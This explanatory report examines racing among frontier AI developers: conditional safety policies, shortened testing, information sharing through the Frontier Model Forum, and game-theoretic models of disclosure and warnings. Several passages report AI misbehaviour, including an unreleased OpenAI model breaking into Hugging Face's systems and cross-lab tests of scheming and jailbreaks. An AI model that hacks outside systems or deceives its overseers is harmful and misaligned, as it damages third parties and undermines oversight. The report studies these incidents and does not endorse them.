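Anthropic has gone further in making its promises conditional. Its earlier policy required it to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would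 set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The policy contains three commitments that depend on rivals:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead:** it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all its close rivals have strong safeguards:** it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models if necessary.
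- **If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost:** it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about its rivals before either applies. If it had a three-month lead but needed five months to make its model safe, its duty to wait could lapse with at least two months of safety work unfinished.

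OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it can confirm that it is well ahead or that all its close rivals are safe. In a close race, Anthropic therefore has no such duty if even one close rival has weak safeguards, or has good ones but can't demonstrate them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

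Anthropic's change is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the company gave competition as a reason. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned a lack of effective regulation. But competition is a more flattering explanation than wanting fewer restrictions, so the company's account doesn't prove that competition caused the change.

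In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a rather negative first reaction but notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Version 3 weakened a promise about future models, which does not by itself show that Anthropic made any particular model less safe.

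According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators are involved.

### Less testing before release

Companies rarely announce that they have cut safety work, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition could explain this, but so could OpenAI's move towards automated tests, which can take less time without checking less. Fortune reported a complaint that the company's updated framework had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

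In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made staff test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Those lapses suggest its staff were short of time, but they don't show whether pressure from rivals was the cause. The longer interval could also have made the tests better.

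### Pauses, delays and weaker models

Companies have more reason to publicise a pause than a shortened test, so the number of known cases of each is a poor measure of how they usually behave. Still, some of the pauses involved important work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

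OpenAI was worried about Astra's hacking abilities, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

OpenAI paused after trailing Anthropic on public tests in June, which suggests that falling behind doesn't always make companies reckless. But the pause may also have been in OpenAI's own interest, since a model that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI also seems to have stayed among the leaders despite the pause, since it was close behind Anthropic by late October.

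The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a lower score on a hacking test to limit misuse of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut the score from 90.5% to 81%. This was a sacrifice because people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. However, the previous model had scored only 33%, so customers still got a large improvement.

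Moonshot also had a practical reason to act before release. It publishes its models' weights, so it can't force users to keep a filter on. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that other people can't simply remove, though they could still train the model on such material themselves. Moonshot may have wanted to prevent attacks, reassure foreign customers or avoid trouble with governments, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone.

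## What can rival developers gain by sharing information?

Rival developers gain most from sharing information that protects all of them without helping anyone build a more capable model. A developer may lose almost nothing by telling its rivals how to block a new kind of attack, whereas spending an extra month on testing gives them a month to catch up. The leading American companies already share some protective information, though probably less than would be good for them as a group. Publishing their discoveries about making AI more capable is much more controversial.

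### Five kinds of information

What a developer gains or loses depends on what it shares. A capability finding is a discovery about how to make models more capable, such as a better training method.

| What a developer shares | Who benefits | What the sharer loses | What a third party could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Rivals, their customers and the public | A selling point, if the method also improves products | Usually little, though attackers may learn how to get around a safeguard |
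| Reports of faults and incidents | Developers of similar models, and anyone the fault could harm | Reputation, and possibly fines or lawsuits | Any fault that developers haven't fixed yet |
| Intelligence on misuse | Other targets of the same attackers | Little | Clues about how developers detect attackers |
| Test results | Customers, governments and the developer of the tested model | Reputation, and some secrecy about its progress | Knowledge of which models are best at dangerous tasks |
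| Capability findings or model weights | Rivals and other users of the technology | Its lead, and some of its income | The capability itself |

These kinds overlap. For example, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A developer that describes one to its rivals is reporting a fault, but attackers can use the same description until every developer has fixed the problem. Whom a developer tells therefore matters as much as what it shares.

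Anthropic (2025) produced a full version and a public version of a pilot report on the risks from its models. The public version left out details that could help people misuse AI or were too commercially sensitive. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, received the full version and could comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. A reviewer that doesn't sell models can see commercial secrets without becoming a stronger competitor, but everyone else then has to trust the reviewer's judgement.

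### Why share a safety method with a rival?

A developer may share a safety method out of pure self-interest, because a rival's disaster could ruin it too. Suppose three developers each have a business worth 100. Each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses, and one of them finds a method that cuts its own chance to 4%. If it keeps the method secret, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

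0.96 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86.6%.

If it shares the method and the others use it, the chance is 0.96³, or 88.5%. Sharing therefore raises the expected value of its own business by about 1.8, so it should share if doing so costs less than 1.8.

Each of its rivals also gains about 1.8. If the developer would lose 3 by sharing, it will keep the method secret, even though the three businesses would gain 5.5 between them. A selfish developer also ignores the fact that sharing would make the public safer. This is the same hazard externality that makes developers too fast, and here it makes them too secretive.

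Rivals may also use some of the extra safety to speed up. In Gan's model, this cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. If it canceled 30% in this example, the developer would gain only about 1.3 by sharing.

Smaller accidents can hurt the whole industry too. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs on AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such curbs could slow companies that had nothing to do with the hack. But a company can also gain customers when a rival is embarrassed, so it has less reason to help prevent small accidents than large ones.

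Developers often give up a significant commercial advantage when they share safety methods, because many of these methods also improve products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) concluded that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, was useful for both capabilities and safety. A company that published exactly how it trains models to reason might make its rivals' models safer, but it would also make them better products. Companies therefore have more reason to share methods with little commercial value, such as a filter for questions about biological weapons.

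Developers may find it easier to share research privately than to publish it. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a company's legal and communications staff might let rivals see research on extreme risks that they wouldn't want made public, because bad publicity is less likely. That would help other developers, but not academics or smaller companies that could use or criticise the research.

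### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers whether the world would benefit if AI developers were more open. He mostly uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, but also considers openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom considers almost any kind of openness desirable in the short term, because more people can use an existing program at very little extra cost. But further openness offered little gain in 2017, since leading companies already published much of their work.

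Over a longer period, openness could reduce investment, since a company earns less from an idea that everyone can copy. Companies would still have some reasons to invest. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start even after publishing. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach its own deposits. Talented researchers often prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom's best guess is that one developer's decision to be more open would speed up AI progress, while a rule that pushed all developers towards openness could speed it up or slow it down.

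The long-term argument is mainly about how close the race becomes. If every developer has the same algorithms, only differences in computing power and data can keep one far ahead of the others. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise ready. A developer with an eight-month lead could do that work and still finish first. If openness had cut its lead to two months, a less careful rival could finish four months before it. A close race also makes it harder to use safeguards that reduce performance, such as one that slows a system a hundredfold.

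If openness speeds up AI, it also gives the world less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish much of their work in any case, so additional openness would probably help capability research more than safety research.

In the long term, sharing information also makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, because more developers can build it. Sharing also lets outsiders help with safety. They may be more useful there than in capability research, because a developer can easily convince itself that its system is safe but can see when the system fails at a task.

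Bostrom therefore reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness:

- **Science and source code:** publication is useful early on but could be dangerous near the end of the race, because it removes the leader's room to pause.
- **Safety methods:** sharing them seems "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.
- **Capabilities and expected progress:** the effects are mixed. Governments and the public can prepare better, but developers may race harder.
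- **Goals and governance:** openness is generally good because it can build trust. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat it.

Developers could also reduce enmity by telling each other their goals. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that lower enmity between teams makes the leader act more safely. But this works only if rivals believe what a developer says about its goals, and a developer with bad intentions would also claim to have good ones.

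Developers might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing their science early and becoming secretive later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, now keeps the weights of its leading models secret, although Bostrom noted that openness was part of its brand.

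It is hard to know when "early" ends. OpenAI and Anthropic now have models that some of their own staff consider too dangerous to release, so the argument for publishing capability research on the grounds that the dangers are far off is much weaker than in 2017.

### Gan's argument for publishing everything

Gan reaches a very different conclusion about capability findings. In a version of the model described earlier, every developer publishes all its findings immediately, and all of them work from the same knowledge. Gan proves that they would then slow down to the pace that a common rule would set.

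Suppose one of three developers can do some extra research. If it keeps the results private, it will finish three months earlier and its rivals will be unaffected. If it publishes them, all three will finish one month earlier. The added danger is the same either way, because each developer's research accounts for a third of the industry's risk.

With private research, the developer's racing threshold is 8.25%, as calculated earlier. Getting its income three months sooner contributes 0.75 percentage points, and a better chance of winning the prize contributes the other 7.5.

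Publication removes both reasons for racing, in two steps:

1. **The contest disappears.** The research moves everyone forward together, so it doesn't improve the developer's chance of winning. That removes the 7.5%.
2. **The hazard externality disappears.** The developer now finishes only one month earlier, not three, but adds just as much danger. Its gain falls from 0.75% to 0.25%, which is also the threshold under a common rule.

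In Gan's main example, removing only the contest would cut the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.33%. Full publication would cut it to 0.06%, the same share as under a common rule, but without anyone having to limit the speed of development.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this:

- **Delay:** a developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's numbers, a six-month head start over two evenly matched rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%. Even one month raises it to 35%.
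- **Private research:** a developer that withholds some of its findings can still use them to get ahead.
- **Foreign rivals:** published findings reach developers in other countries, which the model leaves out.

The delay would be hard to eliminate. As Bostrom notes, other companies need time to understand and copy an idea even if its inventor publishes it at once. They also need enough computing power to use it. Gan's model, with its shared frontier, assumes all developers can benefit equally and immediately, which is unlikely if one has several times as many chips as another.

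Publication isn't self-enforcing either, as Gan acknowledges. Each developer would like to read its rivals' findings while hiding its own best ones. Someone would have to check that companies were publishing everything, including ideas that exist only in a researcher's head or an internal discussion.

Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they assume different degrees of openness. Gan assumes that publication is so complete that nobody can get ahead, while Bostrom expects openness to narrow the leader's advantage without ending the race. Real companies are much closer to Bostrom's scenario. In *Racing to the Precipice*, halving a small gap between two teams halves the leader's safety level, so partial openness could make a race more dangerous even if complete openness would end it.

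### Misuse of open weights

Gan's model also leaves out harm by people who use the published technology. This omission matters most for model weights, because someone who downloads them doesn't have to pay for the training. If ten million people download a model and one in a million wants to do serious harm with it, ten dangerous people have a copy. A company that runs its model on its own computers can close those people's accounts or block a jailbreak for every user, but it can't do either for copies of weights it has published.

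CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the extent of such misuse an open question, and also whether open models would spread power more evenly across the industry. It quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the short-term dangers of proprietary AI greater than any catastrophe people have imagined from misuse of open-source systems. He worries that a few companies' systems will control much of the information people see.

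Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the model. Publishing the weights of a good translation model gives criminals little that they didn't already have. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is much more dangerous, although defenders can use it too. Assessing what a particular model lets people do is therefore more useful than arguing for or against open weights in general.

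Capability findings are somewhat safer to publish than weights because using them to build a powerful model takes expertise and many computers. Developers could also share their findings only with one another. In Gan's model, sharing everything at once would still end the race within the group, but members would have to keep the findings from foreign rivals. The group would also hold a great deal of power, which LeCun and other supporters of openness want to avoid.

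### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for sharing between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another about risks from frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

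- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

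The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits how members may use what they learn through it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's report of a jailbreak to create training data that fixes the same weakness in its own model. The agreement doesn't require members to publish capability findings or weights.

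Such limits lower the commercial cost of sharing, but they are probably hard to police. Researchers who learn that a rival's model has a surprising ability can't forget it when they return to their other work. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as some biology questions. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it didn't give figures or describe an attack that the sharing had prevented. This is good evidence that the companies exchange information,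 but only weak evidence of how much safer it makes them.

The companies may also use the Forum to protect their business. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share methods of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models through distillation. If this is correct, cooperation is easy here because the copying harms all three companies and none has to reveal how it builds its models.

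The Forum's limited membership is a more serious problem. A warning shared only within the Forum doesn't reach xAI or the leading Chinese developers, whose models may have the same weakness. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. Each new member makes the warnings more useful but increases the chance of a leak.

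Even within the group, companies can receive too many reports to act on. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Forum proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks. The rating is based on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It resembles the scores that security specialists give to software flaws. A common scale could help a company decide how urgently a rival's warning needs attention.

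### Telling rivals and telling governments

The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body after a particular kind of event, usually because the law requires it. It wants to keep the two separate so that telling rivals about a problem doesn't automatically create a duty to report it. Otherwise, companies may keep quiet for fear of penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage.

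Suppose a company discovers that its model nearly helped someone carry out an attack before a filter stopped it. Other developers could learn from this, but they probably will not hear about it if the company's lawyers expect a warning to trigger an investigation. The Forum's argument is sensible for cases like this. But its members also have an interest in narrow reporting rules, and if six companies discuss a problem in private, the public and the government may never learn of it.

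Companies sometimes publish their own incident reports. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted in a report on the Hugging Face hack that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. The admission was useful to other developers, though embarrassing for OpenAI. But the hack had harmed another company, so it would have been hard to keep secret. A better test of a developer's willingness to share is whether it reports faults it discovers before they harm anyone.

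### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, then published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that they wouldn't block the tests.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at obeying a business customer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3, but they were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions and was often wrong when it did answer. The two OpenAI models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did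 best.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aligned as well as its own models or better overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly their potential for misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with abuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

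A rival can be a useful tester because it has no reason to overlook faults. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI said Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what it had already found, but they also covered unusual situations, such as ones in which a model might act as a whistleblower. The exchange also revealed problems with the tests. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the difference disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

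The results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. OpenAI developed the prompts for one test by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which probably gave Claude an advantage. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's. Because both were publishing at the same time, each may have had some reason to be polite.

The companies shared test results with each other and the public, but they tested only models that were already on sale, so the results couldn't influence those models' release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show the tester how far its rival had got.

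### The joint statement on cryptography

The two companies faced a harder decision in 2026, when their unreleased models helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects data on the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately. They also said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

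What they shared depended on the audience. They reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses existed and that everyone should move to the newer standards sooner. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name the affected algorithms, disclose their methods, give the exact dates of their discoveries, or say whether they had shown each other the details.

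Anthropic had been much more open in July. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals little they could use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people already rely on.

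Keeping the details secret added to the confusion. Earlier that week, even cybersecurity experts had struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On Monday, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged faster upgrades, while the government denied in a second statement that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Naming the affected algorithms might have calmed some people, but would also have shown attackers where to look.

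In this case, people can protect themselves without knowing the details because the replacement standards already exist. People often can't do this with AI faults. A developer usually needs to see a jailbreak to check whether its own model is vulnerable, so a public warning without details would be of little use, and a private channel like the Forum's is more suitable.

Complete silence would probably not have kept the weaknesses secret for long. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third might too, and might not report them. The companies made a similar point when they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

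## Can knowledge of a rival's progress make the race more dangerous?

Knowledge of a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, mainly when two developers learn that they are nearly level and a small lead is enough to win. When luck plays a large part in who wins, the same knowledge can make the race safer. A developer that warns about a dangerous model also reveals that it has one, which in theory can spur a rival to go faster. The best-known examples from 2026 don't show that this happened.

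### Three levels of information

Armstrong and colleagues solve their model, in which teams trade safety for speed, under three conditions. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking, and enmity is how much a team minds losing.

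| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the second, if both teams choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but its AI works only 90% of the time, so its expected payoff falls slightly below 0.5. A team that knew it was just behind its rival would find the same cut much more attractive.

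"Racing to the Precipice" describes its no-information case, in which teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', as close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models on dozens of tests, so the choice between private and public information matters more.

With private information, a team's safety rises with its own capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1, safety equals half the team's capability, up to a maximum of 1. Only weak teams take large risks, and the stronger team always wins, so the winner is very dangerous only if both teams are weak. With public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. Two random teams have a 1% chance of both being in the bottom tenth of the capability range, but a 19% chance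 of being within a tenth of the range of each other.

The last row is an exception. With private information, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67, because it can't rule out a rival that is nearly as strong. With public information, a team that is far enough ahead knows it has nothing to fear, so it takes every precaution. This happens a quarter of the time. The paper therefore suggests encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep their knowledge private otherwise. It also notes that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

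### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and give a state that leads by a score of d a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

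where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 55% if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result for public information approaches that of the earlier model.

Public information is riskier than private information only in decisive races. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. Below that, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capability. No information is at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

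Luck affects the outcome most when rivals are close. If the smallest lead wins, two evenly matched states that can see each other's progress will cut almost all their safety precautions. When luck plays a larger role, a small lead improves the chance of winning only slightly, so these states gain little by cutting safety and quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's progress become careful more slowly. The weak ones take risks because they expect to be well behind, and a small increase in luck does little to change that.

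Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as progress becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent far more on the project. AI developers may follow a similar path. A small lead doesn't yet seem to decide much, but it could if AI begins to do most of the leading developer's research. Openness about progress might help for years before becoming dangerous, with no clear sign of when to stop sharing.

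The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its mathematics. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The paper suggests that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering that it was ahead.

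Sputnik is a better example of public information speeding up a close race. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases show that each effect is possible, but not which is more common, because they were chosen to illustrate the model.

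Both models initially assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits AI companies poorly, since a developer in second place also trains and tests dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, states choose 45% less safety if the loser's system matters as much as the winner's, unless they already had more than enough safety. A state's caution puts only that state at a disadvantage in the race, while its rival shares the benefit.

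Neither model lets rivals react to each other over time, so both leave out the possibility that visible progress helps them restrain one another.

### A warning with two audiences

In these models, developers don't decide how much their rivals know, but real developers often can. A developer considering a safety warning must weigh protecting people against alerting a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies this choice.

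Developer A tests its model and finds proof of a dangerous capability. A may also have reached an important research milestone, which would make it "advanced", though its rival B could still catch up. A can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real and helps defenders protect themselves, but doesn't mention the milestone. B sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate.

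B has two things to consider. The danger is real, which makes hurrying riskier. But advanced developers find dangerous capabilities more often than others do, so A may be ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **q = 0.6:** of the developers that find such a danger, 60% are advanced.
- **u = 0.4:** B gains from accelerating only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that A is advanced. This already allows for the extra risk.
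- **K_H = 2:** an advanced developer loses 2 if B accelerates, because it has a valuable lead.
- **K_L = 1:** any other developer loses 1.

A gains b from giving a warning, but preparing one takes effort, for example to check the evidence and remove details that attackers could use. Suppose b is 1.4 and the effort, measured in the same units, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A warns if the effort is less than b minus its expected loss from B's response.

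If B never accelerated after a warning, developers would be equally willing to warn whether or not they were advanced. A would then have a 60% chance of being advanced when it warned, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated after a warning, an advanced developer would lose 2 to gain 1.4 by warning, so it would never warn. Only developers that weren't advanced would warn, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

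The equilibrium lies in between. B accelerates just often enough to keep many advanced developers silent, until a warning means exactly a 40% chance that A is advanced and B is indifferent. Ding shows that the chance of acceleration is b/b†, up to a maximum of 100%, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8.

With b at 1.4, B accelerates after half of all warnings. The second column shows what happens if b rises to 2.1.

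| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a warning triggers acceleration | 50% | 75% |
| Advanced developers that warn about a danger they find | 4% | 6% |
| Other developers that warn | 9% | 13.5% |
| B's belief that a developer that warns is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Dangerous findings followed by a warning | 6% | 9% |
| Dangerous findings followed by a warning and acceleration | 3% | 6.75% |

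The rates of warning are low because the range of costs is wide. A narrower range would raise all the rates but leave the ratio between them the same. Given the same evidence, an advanced developer is four-ninths as likely to warn as a less advanced one. The developers closest to the frontier, whose warnings the public may most need to hear, are therefore the most likely to keep quiet.

### Rewards for warning

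A government might try to get more warnings by paying for them or by protecting developers from penalties when they give one. In the example, a reward that raises b from 1.4 to 2.1 produces 50% more warnings. But it more than doubles the number of warnings that lead B to accelerate, because each warning is also more likely to provoke B.

An official who examined the published warnings would not notice this, because they would still be accurate and 40% would still come from advanced developers. The extra reward leads more of the advanced developers to speak, and B accelerates more often until enough of them fall silent again. If rivals differ in how much they lose by speeding up, the share does rise, but by less than it would if their behaviour stayed the same.

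If the benefit b is too small (no more than K_L), there is a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would treat any warning as proof that the sender was advanced. Ding considers this outcome fragile, since developers that aren't advanced have the most to gain by warning, and B should realise this.

### When a warning still lowers the risk

Whether warnings make an accident less likely depends on how much defenders can do with them. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration adds 4. With these numbers, a warning in the case above cuts the risk by an average of 1 point when the reward, b, is 1.4 (3 − 0.5 × 4). The two effects cancel when b is 2.1 (3 − 0.75 × 4), and warnings raise the risk on average when b is any larger.

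Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model. A's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, so A would stay silent if it expected B's response to create more danger than the defenders removed.

However, A ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else, so it may warn too rarely. Suppose A would lose 25 in an accident, so that cutting the risk by 3 percentage points is worth 0.75 to it. A reward of 0.3 would raise b to 1.05, the level that makes accidents least likely. If A already stood to lose enough from an accident, even a small reward would do more harm than good.

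The guarantee also fails if A and the public face different dangers. A warning might protect A's customers while B's haste endangers people whom A has no reason to consider. Publicity is another outside reward, so a company may make an alarming announcement that wins customers even if the rival's response leaves everyone less safe.

### Telling only the defenders

A confidential channel can greatly reduce the problem. If A could warn defenders without B finding out, and no public channel existed, B would learn nothing and keep to its planned pace. Public warnings would be better only if they reached enough additional defenders to outweigh the acceleration and silence they cause.

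Developers can often choose between a public warning and a confidential report. Suppose that b is 1.4 for a public warning and 1.2 for a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders and so cuts the risk by 2.2 points instead of 3. B then accelerates after 10% of public warnings, down from 50%. If it accelerated more often, every advanced developer would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer indicate progress. The share of advanced developers that report a danger rises from 4% to 12%, with about half using each channel. Overall, accident risk falls about five times as much as with public warnings alone.

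This works only if the rival doesn't see the report. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is therefore the wrong channel for it, because the Forum's members are the rivals. A government agency or the makers of the affected software would be more suitable, as long as they didn't leak the report.

The model also depends on B being able to catch up. If A's lead were too large, B could give up after learning of it, as in other research on technology races that Ding cites. Advanced developers would then have a reason to warn more often.

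### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's first illustration is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement on 7 April about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave dozens of organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software, and withheld the details of many unrepaired flaws.

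The danger seems to have been real. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A rival has an obvious interest in saying this, but the remark shows that he saw the announcement as an advertisement for the model as well as a warning. Observers in China also saw its commercial side. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects reactions that include an argument that Mythos counts against the business models of Chinese developers.

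OpenAI's actions over the next few weeks look like those of a company catching up:

- Two days after the announcement, The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026) passed on an Axios report that OpenAI was planning a similar model, with a similarly gradual release.
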